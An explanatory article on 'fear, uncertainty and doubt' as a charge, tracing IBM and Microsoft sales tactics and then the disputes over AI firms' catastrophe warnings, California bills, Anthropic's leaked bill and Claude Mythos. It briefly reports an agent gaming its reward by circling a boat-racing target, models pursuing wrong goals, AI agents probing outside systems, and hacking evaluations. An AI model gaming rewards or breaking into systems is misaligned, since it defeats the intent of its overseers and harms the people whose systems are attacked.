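# Fear, uncertainty and doubt (FUD) as a charge against warnings about AI

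## What FUD means and where the charge comes from

Fear, uncertainty and doubt (FUD) is the practice of spreading vague worry to influence someone's choice. People nearly always use the term to accuse a competitor or an opponent. It became well known in the computer industry as a complaint about how IBM sold its machines in the 1970s, and later spread to other industries and to politics.

Some researchers, company heads and campaigners warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future, which they call existential risks. Critics answer that such warnings sell products, win favourable laws or draw attention from harms AI already causes, and FUD is now one of several names for this criticism. The name combines two separate questions, whether the speaker gains from the warning and whether the warning is true. A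 roofer who says a roof will leak stands to gain if the owner believes it, but the roof may still leak.

### How it worked on a mainframe buyer

Gene Amdahl was the principal architect of System/360, IBM's mainframe line of the 1960s, and left IBM in 1970 to run his own company, according to the Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Gene M. Amdahl Papers*. Amdahl Corporation built "plug-compatible" machines, which ran IBM's software and worked with IBM's disk and tape drives, so a customer could replace the processor and keep everything else. The first one went to a NASA centre in June 1975. It was about twice as fast as the comparable IBM model at about the same price and took up a third of the floor space.

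IBM had little to answer with on specifications. According to Amdahl, its sales force relied on customers' anxiety instead. The remark that made the term famous survives in the *FUD* entry of the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang: FUD is what "IBM sales people instill in the minds of potential customers" who are thinking of buying from Amdahl.

FUD worked as a sales method partly because computers were so expensive. In 1977 Amdahl charged $780,000 just to upgrade a customer from one model to a faster one, and a firm that bought a whole mainframe lived with it for years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping computing's FUD factor at bay* adds that standards were closed then, so one maker's computers could not communicate with another's, and a buyer who chose badly was stuck.

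The manager who signed the order also had a personal reason to choose IBM. People treated the breakdown of an IBM machine as bad luck, but they blamed the manager if a machine from a little-known firm broke down. Salesmen used to say, "No one was ever fired for buying IBM." The company gets the savings from a cheaper machine, while the manager gets the blame if it fails, so a small chance of failure can outweigh a large discount for the manager even when the cheaper machine is worth the risk for the company.

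The salesperson then drops a hint. Citizendium's *Fear, uncertainty and doubt*, an online encyclopedia article, describes some, but not all, IBM representatives going to executives, especially those with no technical training. The hint works best if it is vague, because a customer who hears that a rival's processor fails every forty days may test it, but has nothing to test if the salesperson only wonders aloud whether so small a company will be around in five years. The Jargon File entry describes salespeople promising good things to customers who stayed with IBM and suggesting that "Dark Shadows" hung over everybody else's equipment.

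Doubt about the rival machine is enough, even if the buyer never concludes that it is bad, because IBM is the choice that needs no defending. Even a postponed decision would do, because according to Citizendium, salespeople often preferred no purchase at all to a sale by a competitor.

Some of the worry was justified. Amdahl's machines depended on staying compatible with whatever IBM did next, and IBM at first refused to service its own equipment where customers had connected it to an Amdahl system. Amdahl also had a commercial interest in accusing IBM. Tech Monitor reported a speech from the late 1980s in which he predicted that IBM would make its products needlessly complex and play its "trump card", FUD. In the same speech he announced a desktop mainframe from a new venture, Andor Systems. His commercial interest is a fair reason to treat his account of IBM with some care, but not much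 of a reason to reject it.

### Who coined it

The evidence that Amdahl invented the term is weaker than most retellings suggest. The three words appear in that order in a 1917 letter from a quarrel over Catholicism in the American state of Georgia, where the writer called suspicion a sign of all three. The abbreviation was in print by 15 September 1975, when a parks district in Sacramento, California, advertised a seminar by asking newspaper readers whether they suffered from a "FUD" complex. The word researcher Garson O'Toole (2026), in *fud*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found that advertisement. Another 1975 example, from a clothing-trade magazine called *Clothes*, is repeated more often, but neither O'Toole nor the linguist Ben Zimmer (2026), in *fud*, could confirm it.

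Amdahl was certainly using the term FUD against IBM by 1979. O'Toole found a front-page report in *Computer Weekly* of 29 March that year, according to which Amdahl had described IBM's marketing techniques as FUD and had then clashed in public with Jacques Maisonrouge, the chairman of IBM's World Trade Corporation. O'Toole does not know where the famous quotation first appeared, but it was in the printed edition of the Jargon File by 1991. In that edition Amdahl "defined" FUD, but FOLDOC's *FUD* (1995), an entry in an online computing dictionary that drew on the Jargon File, credited Amdahl with inventing the acronym. Amdahl probably did more than anyone to attach the term to the computer business, but nobody has shown that Amdahl coined it.

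### Caldera v. Microsoft

According to the Jargon File entry, people increasingly applied the term FUD to Microsoft after 1990. The charge against Microsoft reached a court in a dispute over DR DOS, an operating system that Digital Research launched in 1988 to compete with Microsoft's MS-DOS. Novell bought Digital Research in 1991. In July 1996 Caldera, a small Utah company, bought DR DOS from Novell, together with the right to sue over it, and immediately sued Microsoft.

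Caldera's *Complaint* alleged that Microsoft tried to persuade buyers that DR DOS would not work with Windows, through false public statements by its executives and error messages in test versions of Windows 3.1. A later brief by Caldera listed creating "fear, uncertainty and doubt" as one of four predatory practices, alongside restrictive licences, tying one product to another, and "vaporware", meaning false announcements of future products.

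Microsoft accepted the word FUD, which is unusual for a party accused of it. Microsoft (1999) argued that FUD means raising issues of fact about a competitor's product and is "a lawful and appropriate sales tactic". Its staff had called DR DOS risky, a clone and untested by Microsoft, and the company maintained that none of this was false. It added that the error message had never appeared in a version of Windows on sale, and that DR DOS was not fully compatible with Windows 3.1.

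District Judge Benson (1999), in *Caldera, Inc. v Microsoft Corp*, quoted an internal Microsoft message on the need to "create the reputation for problems and incompatibilities", so that people would decide against DR DOS 6 without knowing the details. Marketing staff were told to answer questions about compatibility by saying there was "no way to know in the future what will work". That is true of almost any software, and no customer could refute it. A Microsoft employee who had tried the earlier DR DOS 5.0 with many programs had told an executive that it ran every program the employee knew.

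In June 1999 the judge refused to dismiss the claim that Microsoft had disparaged DR DOS. This allowed the claim to go to trial, but the companies settled in January 2000 for an undisclosed sum. Directions on Microsoft (2000), an analysts' newsletter, observed that the settlement kept some of Microsoft's questionable business tactics from being aired in court. Papers in another case revealed in 2009 that Microsoft had paid $280 million. That sum covered every claim in the suit, including licensing, so it doesn't show how much Microsoft paid over the FUD claim alone. Because the case settled, the court never decided whether FUD by itself broke the law.

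### Claims that nobody can check

Microsoft's lawyers defined FUD as statements of fact about a product. Some years later, three Microsoft researchers, Florêncio, Herley and Shostack, gave it nearly the opposite meaning in *FUD*, an essay on computer security: "non-falsifiable claims that promote fear, uncertainty or doubt". A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "This program crashes when it opens a file larger than one megabyte" is falsifiable because anyone can open such a file. To make "Hackers are unstoppable" falsifiable, someone would have to say which hackers and what would count as stopping them.

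Their examples come from their own field. Security firms and officials quoted precise sums for quantities nobody had defined, and figures that couldn't be traced to an accountable source. A count of malicious programs in circulation sounds alarming but doesn't show how many of them ever infect a machine. The three ask who lost the money if cybercrime costs a trillion dollars, and where the cybercrime billionaires are. They recommend asking where any frightening number came from and how anyone would measure it.

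They also offer an explanation for why such claims last. Somebody has more interest in a high number than anyone has in a low or even an accurate one. Bad numbers then crowd out good ones. If everyone already "knows" that changing passwords every 90 days reduces harm, nobody pays for the experiment that would test it. Exaggeration also spreads, because once someone overstates one threat tenfold, people who worry about another have to overstate theirs.

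This definition usefully leaves out motive. A sincere person's claim can be FUD, and a salesperson's claim is not FUD if it is specific and testable. The definition is also narrower than ordinary use, since a plain lie about a rival's machine is falsifiable and so would not count. (Florêncio and colleagues do not quite keep to it themselves. They also blame FUD for spreading false facts, and a claim has to be checkable before anyone can call it false.) The definition needs care when applied to warnings about the future. "AI will one day be dangerous" sets no date and describes no event, so nothing could ever count against it. A forecast that a given kind of system will be able to do a given thing within two years is falsifiable, and it would be a mistake to call it FUD only because the two years are not up. A vague worry may still turn out to be right, though it gives the listener very little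 to act on.

### Warning about one's own product

IBM spread fear of its competitors' machines, whereas AI companies warn about their own products. An IBM salesperson who told customers in 1975 that an IBM mainframe might ruin them would have sold fewer mainframes. Anyone who calls an AI company's warnings FUD therefore has to explain how the company profits from making people afraid of what it sells.

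Critics have offered more than one account of how AI companies might gain from warning about their own products. A claim that a product is dangerously powerful is also a claim that it is powerful, which may appeal to buyers and investors. The other main account is regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry, or its largest firms, bends the rules or the regulators to its own advantage. Suppose a government, alarmed by an industry's warnings, requires a licence that costs ten million dollars a year. The largest firms can easily afford it but a start-up cannot, so the firms that gave the warning have one fewer competitor. On this account, the firms need to persuade legislators rather than customers. Legislators, like the old mainframe manager, have a reason to be cautious, because far more people will blame them for a disaster that someone predicted than for a precaution that proves unnecessary.

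It is easy to claim that almost anyone has a profit motive, so it helps to ask the same four questions in every case. These questions are only a rule of thumb.

- Does the speaker gain if people believe the warning? Money counts, and so do favourable laws, influence and attention.
- Can anyone check the claim, now or by some stated date?
- Does the speaker's conduct fit the claim? People who believe in a danger usually pay something to avoid it.
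- Do people without the interest agree, and did they reach their view on their own evidence?

The DR DOS case shows how they work. Microsoft plainly gained from doubts about DR DOS. The claim that it would not run with Windows could be tested, though the line about there being no way to know could not. As for conduct, Microsoft refused Digital Research's request for an advance copy of Windows 3.1, which would have helped Digital Research's engineers fix any incompatibility. Microsoft replied that no company has to show unreleased work to a competitor. Caldera also alleged that independent tests had found the earlier version of DR DOS compatible and that Microsoft kept those tests from computer makers. On the whole, these answers favour Caldera, but Microsoft may still have been right that DR DOS 6 had some real faults.

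### What a motive does to a warning

An example with invented numbers shows how much a motive should count. Suppose a new technology has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a firm that profits from alarm will issue a warning with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. Of 1,000 such technologies, 100 are dangerous, and the firm warns about 80 of them. The other 900 are safe, and it warns about 540 of those. Of the 620 warnings, 80 are correct, so a listener who hears the firm's warning should raise the estimate from 10% to about 13%.

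Suppose a disinterested expert took the firm's place and also warned with probability 0.8 if the danger is real, but with probability of only 0.1 if it is not. The expert would give 80 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, and the estimate would go up to about 47%. The firm and the expert are equally likely to warn of real danger and differ only in how often they raise false alarms. In general, the odds of danger after a warning are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the warning's probability if the danger is real to its probability if it is not. This ratio is 8 for the expert and 1⅓ for the firm.

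So the motive removes nearly all of the warning's value as evidence of danger, but it does not make the warning evidence of safety. If the firm warned about every technology, whether or not it was dangerous, its warning would leave the estimate at 10%. A warning would lower the estimate only if the firm were more likely to warn about safe technologies than about dangerous ones, and greed alone gives it no reason to do that.

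When a firm's motive weakens its warning as evidence, warnings from other sources can make up for it. If the expert also warns, on separate evidence, the estimate rises from 13% to about 54%. It should barely change if the expert has only read the firm's press release.

The result is also very different for a firm that loses customers by warning, and so is reluctant to do it. If it warns with probability 0.5 when the danger is real and 0.05 when it is not, its warning would raise the estimate from 10% to about 53%, which is higher than the disinterested expert's warning would raise it. Much of the dispute over AI companies is about which of these two firms they resemble.

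## The charge that AI companies warn of danger to win favourable laws

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong it could go "quite wrong". He proposed a new federal agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licences. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

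Critics saw this as the start of regulatory capture, in which alarmed legislators demand licences, tests and audits, and start-ups that cannot afford them give up. Open models, which anyone can run and alter, may fare even worse, because their developers cannot vouch for what a model will do after they release it.

Any of these steps can fail. Legislators may do nothing, exempt small firms, or write rules that cost the large firm more than it was losing to competitors. Altman addressed the exemption when he told the senators that a burden OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not would itself be a danger. He also told them that he held no equity in OpenAI.

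OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it did not simply want strict rules. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the "high risk" category of the EU's AI law. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. A company that wanted rules that suited it, strict or not, might have behaved this way, but so might one that changed its mind.

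### Baptists and bootleggers

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrowed the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that two groups supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists thought Sunday drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason for the law. Bootleggers sold illegal liquor and made more money when the legal shops were shut. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers include chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out competitors.

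This version can explain a great deal because it doesn't need anyone to lie about the danger. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the danger is real, since a Sunday closing law may reduce drunkenness even while it enriches bootleggers. Andreessen argued separately that AI will not want to kill anyone. He has an interest too, because his firm, a16z, invests in start-ups. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, the firm argues that state AI bills load compliance costs onto small developers.

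In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. In the same week Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of lobbying on a massive scale to capture the regulation of AI. He wrote on X that if the fear-mongering worked, a handful of companies would control the technology. Meta was then giving its models away, so it stood to lose from rules against open release.

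Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this. He described three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as deepfakes, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term danger from much more general systems. He said work on the longer-term danger had to begin well before it arrived. This is a reasonable defence of the warning, but LeCun had complained about lobbying, and Hassabis's list of risks doesn't show what Google was asking legislators for.

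Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern neural networks, gave Ng a better answer by pointing out that he had left Google that spring to speak freely about the threat. His departure is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies created the fear, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that they used a fear that already existed.

### Two California bills

In 2024 the argument came up in debate over California's SB 1047, a bill by the state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and answer in court if a model caused a catastrophe. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train.

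Those two figures were roughly equivalent. In 2024 a standard training chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rented for around $2 an hour. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million. Few companies could spend that on one model, and most that could were very large or had very large backers. As chips improve, more firms cross a threshold in operations every year, but the threshold in dollars would still have excluded cheap models.

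Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which requires much less. The biggest developers must disclose their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* puts the threshold for a "frontier model" in such state laws at the same 10²⁶ operations. The main duties apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

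| Company | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No endorsement; asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements |
| Google | Opposed | No endorsement |
| Meta | Opposed | No endorsement; called it a positive step once signed |
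| xAI | Elon Musk, its head, said California should probably pass it | No endorsement |
| Andreessen Horowitz (investor) | Opposed | Argued that California's proposals risked exceeding a state's powers |

Three of the largest AI companies fought SB 1047, although the bill was a chance to get the costly rules they supposedly want in order to shut out small competitors. In a long post of December 2026, Amodei wrote that all the big companies loathed the bill far more than ordinary legislation. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) carried the post in full in Chinese translation. Amodei says he spent weeks on the bill and read up on the economics of regulatory capture. He concluded that capture does happen in some industries, but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation made almost no sense. He adds that one investor threatened Anthropic in the style of the mafia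 to make it oppose the bill outright. Amodei has a stake in the dispute, but the other companies' opposition was public at the time.

Anthropic's own support was qualified, and the company asked California to make SB 1047 less prescriptive. According to a letter attributed to Anthropic and quoted in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, the state should stop dictating precautions and concentrate on "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". One commenter doubted that the letter was real, though Amodei has since said he wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments. Legislators adopted several of the company's suggestions.

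Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. That is evidence of good faith, but Anthropic gave up very little by backing the bill, since it noted itself that the bill would formalise practices it and other leading companies already followed.

The thresholds seriously weaken the claim about start-ups. A start-up that trains small models or has little revenue is exempt from the main duties of SB 53, which apply to Anthropic and its biggest rivals. The claim about open models is stronger. A start-up may never train a large model but still depend on one that Meta gives away. If the liability in SB 1047 had persuaded Meta to stop publishing its models, that start-up would have been harmed by a law that did not apply to it. This concern is much weaker for SB 53, which mostly requires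 disclosure.

None of this rules out regulatory capture, since a firm can fight one bill and get what it wants from the next. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing partly that such rules should come from Washington. That is a reasonable constitutional position, but it also suits a company that would rather lobby one legislature than fifty. The companies have continued to disagree, which suggests they are not closely coordinated. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supported the AI provisions of a Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI objected and recommended a requirement closer to one in Illinois.

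### Clark, Sacks and "appropriate fear"

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the speech *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In it, he compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. But with AI, Clark said, the light shows "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He also said that some people are spending a lot of money to convince everyone that it is only a pile of clothes.

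In the speech, Clark recalled a 2016 experiment at OpenAI in which a program learned to play a boat-racing game for points. The boat never finished the race because it kept circling to hit the same high-scoring target, setting itself on fire each time. Clark argued that training a language model to be "helpful" has the same difficulty, since the score never quite matches what people want. He also said that, in tests, Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of being aware of its situation, and that AI was starting to write parts of the software used to build its successors.

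Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, monitor their platforms for harm to children and mental health, and publish details about models that pursue the wrong goals. Clark did not ask for licences. But one sentence could add to a reader's suspicion: "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser and a venture capitalist, replied the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported his post, in which he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The quarrel was about legislation as well as a speech. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) traced it as much to state laws as to federal ones, and Anthropic had helped to defeat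 a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He also told Sacks on X that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic* reported.

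Amodei (2025) replied more fully on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed to the $500 million exemption in SB 53, saying that Anthropic had supported it and proposed an early version of it. The company preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, he said, but could not wait for Congress, and the Senate had struck out the ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1. He added that damaging start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

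The exemption is the strong part of that reply, because a firm trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to propose exempting them. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could need the start-ups that rent its model as customers while wanting to be rid of those that train competing models. Sacks gave no example of a start-up that SB 53 had harmed, though the law had been enacted two weeks earlier and had not yet taken effect.

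Much of Clark's warning is too vague to test. "There will surely be some crisis" includes no date and no criterion for what would count as one. But other researchers can examine the test results and the boat that went round in circles, and Sacks did not dispute either. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, took the core of the charge to be that talk of AI safety is a mere commercial tactic. That is a claim about why Clark spoke, and it would not change this evidence even if Sacks were right.

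### The leaked bill

By June 2026 Anthropic was asking for much more than disclosure. It published a framework calling for mandatory testing of powerful models and government power to block dangerous ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules "to lock in its own dominance". Many of the accusations that followed were instead that the rules were too weak.

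On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

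The draft would also have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, while leaving laws on child safety and civil rights alone. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists SB 53 among the laws affected, along with laws in New York and Illinois. This was awkward because Amodei had used Anthropic's support for SB 53 to answer Sacks a year earlier.

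Hashim compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced that July. Both would override much the same state laws, and Hashim thought Anthropic's draft better on company security and on models that escape containment. But *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) requires the outside organisations that check models to hold a licence, whereas evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected these evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft also told courts to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users but, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed, not the harm of failing to block it.

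*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a defence of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the draft translated the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and was not a list of everything Anthropic wanted. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that a court should guard it against abuse, much as courts act on urgent dangers in workplaces. He said the damage thresholds came directly from California law and did not absolve companies of liability. He promised to revise the language on state laws.

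The thresholds in Anthropic's draft match those in California's SB 53, but SB 53 uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must assess and write about, while the draft uses them to determine when the government may stop a model. A threshold that is sensible for requiring a report may be far too high for permitting an intervention.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks advanced AI could end in catastrophe, rejected the comparison with workplaces. He argued that officials can weigh costs against benefits when dealing with ordinary workplace dangers, but a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, and noted that workplace law already lets a court issue an emergency order without notice to the employer. He took the danger of government abuse seriously, but wrote that the draft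 "looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests".

Brian Merchant, a journalist and long-standing critic of the technology industry, does not share Anthropic's view of the danger. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the draft bill a "bad joke" and a means of regulatory capture, which would require very little of Anthropic while using up the political will for anything stronger. He pointed out that none of the incidents reported that summer, in which AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems, seemed to have caused damage on the scale of the bill's thresholds. He overstated the bill's leniency when he wrote that it would let models carry the risk of killing dozens of people "without penalty". The thresholds limit when the government may block a model, and on Cimino's account the victims could still sue.

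Sacks had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it sought rules heavy enough to crush start-ups. Merchant made the same charge but thought the company wanted rules too light to change anything. Because the term covers both schemes, the charge is unclear until the accuser says which rule would benefit the company and how. Mowshowitz's objection is the hardest for Anthropic to dismiss as hostility to regulation or disbelief in the danger, because he accepts the danger and wants stricter rules than the company proposed. Hashim suspected that Anthropic was acting more from self-protection than greed, and saw the draft as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted.

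In the post that 凤凰网科技 translated, Amodei conceded that the draft's language on state laws was too broad and that he had not read the text before it circulated. He defended the role of the courts, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models never has to justify its decisions and may grow lax, while one that has to convince a judge will do its work properly. That may be true if the agency has enough evidence to take to the judge, but under the draft much of that evidence would have come from evaluators whom the developer could pay. Amodei also promised that Anthropic would support mandatory audits, the power to block models on safety grounds, and federal rules that mainly set a minimum which states could exceed. He said the next few months would be an intense period for AI legislation, so there should soon be bills to compare with his promise.

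## The charge that warnings about Claude Mythos were a sales pitch

Critics who call an AI company's warnings a sales pitch usually argue that a model able to do great harm must also be able to do valuable work, so warning about the model advertises it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects this argument in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, where he summarizes it as the claim that an AI clever enough to wipe out humanity "must be smart enough for your business workflow".

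The argument works only when the danger comes from something the product does well. Faulty brakes make a car dangerous but no better, so a warning about them wouldn't help sell it. Hacking is different, because a model that understands software well enough to break into it can probably also write and repair it. Anthropic's own web page about Claude Mythos, *Project Glasswing*, calls the model's strength in security "a direct result of that broader capability", meaning its skill at coding and at working through tasks on its own.

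Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that relies on a technology's hype and adds to it. Vice later invited him onto a podcast to apply the idea to predictions of AI catastrophe. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on American AI regulation, gives the example of US Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that emotion recognition, software that is supposed to read people's feelings, would let governments pick out dissidents with great accuracy. The paper argues that the software cannot do this, and that such worries help the software's makers persuade employers and police that it works.

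If the software did work, Merkley would simply have been describing a danger. The charge of criti-hype depends on whether the technology is as powerful as the critic assumes. People now apply the word to companies as well, and the same condition holds. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) uses the word for exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a company's own technology. Jones accepts that AI attacks on critical infrastructure are a serious risk, but complains that constant exaggeration makes such risks harder to take seriously.

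### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of a language model called GPT-2. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), cited "concerns about malicious applications", such as fake news and spam. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, both later at Anthropic, co-wrote it. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discussed accusations that OpenAI was seeking hype. The digital-rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model but refused academics, and had published only a bulleted list of risks, so outsiders could not judge how alarming the model was. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI*, expected people to grow sceptical of machine-written text, as they had of edited photographs, and wanted OpenAI to at least commit to a release date.

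OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model after nine months. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, it knew by then of five other groups that had replicated GPT-2. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its research partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, so its concern had some basis. But the episode gave later critics an example of a company that had withheld a model as dangerous and then released it without visible harm.

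### Mythos and the bomb shelter

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to make it generally available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and several other large partners, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became common. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use, and reported that Mythos had already found thousands of "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers.

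About two weeks later Sam Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that this was "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that he compared it to announcing a plan to drop a bomb on your head and then adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman also suggested that some people in the industry use safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands, and promised that OpenAI would lean towards wider release.

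Six months earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to get favourable laws, whereas Altman accused it of using fear to get customers. He had a point, because anyone who sells protection gains from fear of the threat. His $100 million figure was unfair, since that was the value of the usage Anthropic was giving away. But free samples are also a way of selling, and the listed price for participants was $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Altman also ran a direct competitor, so his accusation deserves the same caution as Amdahl's complaints about IBM.

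OpenAI had begun restricting access to its own hacking-capable models. In February it started an invitation-only programme that gave security organisations models with fewer safeguards. Within days of the Mythos announcement, Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* reported that the company was preparing another security product for a small set of partners. On 7 May, about two weeks after Altman's remark became public, OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure.

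Altman was not entirely inconsistent. As Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) explained, OpenAI also offered a version of GPT-5.5 with stricter safeguards, while Anthropic let only about 40 organisations use Mythos at all. Still, OpenAI accepted that hacking ability was a reason to restrict a model. In September it announced that only a small group would get the most advanced security features of its next model, Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue. Altman's comparison to selling bomb shelters therefore applied to OpenAI too.

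### Could Mythos do what Anthropic claimed?

Anthropic's claims about Mythos were specific enough for outsiders to check, unlike the warnings from IBM's salespeople, which customers could not test. The best evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that does not sell models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* includes results from "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve something hidden there. Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

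The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over fully, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos could not complete a second simulation, which concerned industrial equipment, but that a newer version of the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts a month later and the company network in 6 of 10.

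Real networks are often harder targets than the simulated ones, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access to the network, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The headlines about Mythos implied a greater capability, though even this one would be bad news for a small firm that is behind on its updates.

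Anthropic's lead over its competitors was also short. By early May the institute had tested GPT-5.5 on the company network, and the model finished in 2 of 10 attempts. A difference of one attempt in ten is too small to rank the two models. In February the institute had estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute found that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded that rate, though it did not know whether the faster growth would continue.

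The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The day after the announcement, researchers at the security firm Aisle had found that widely available models could already detect some of the same flaws.

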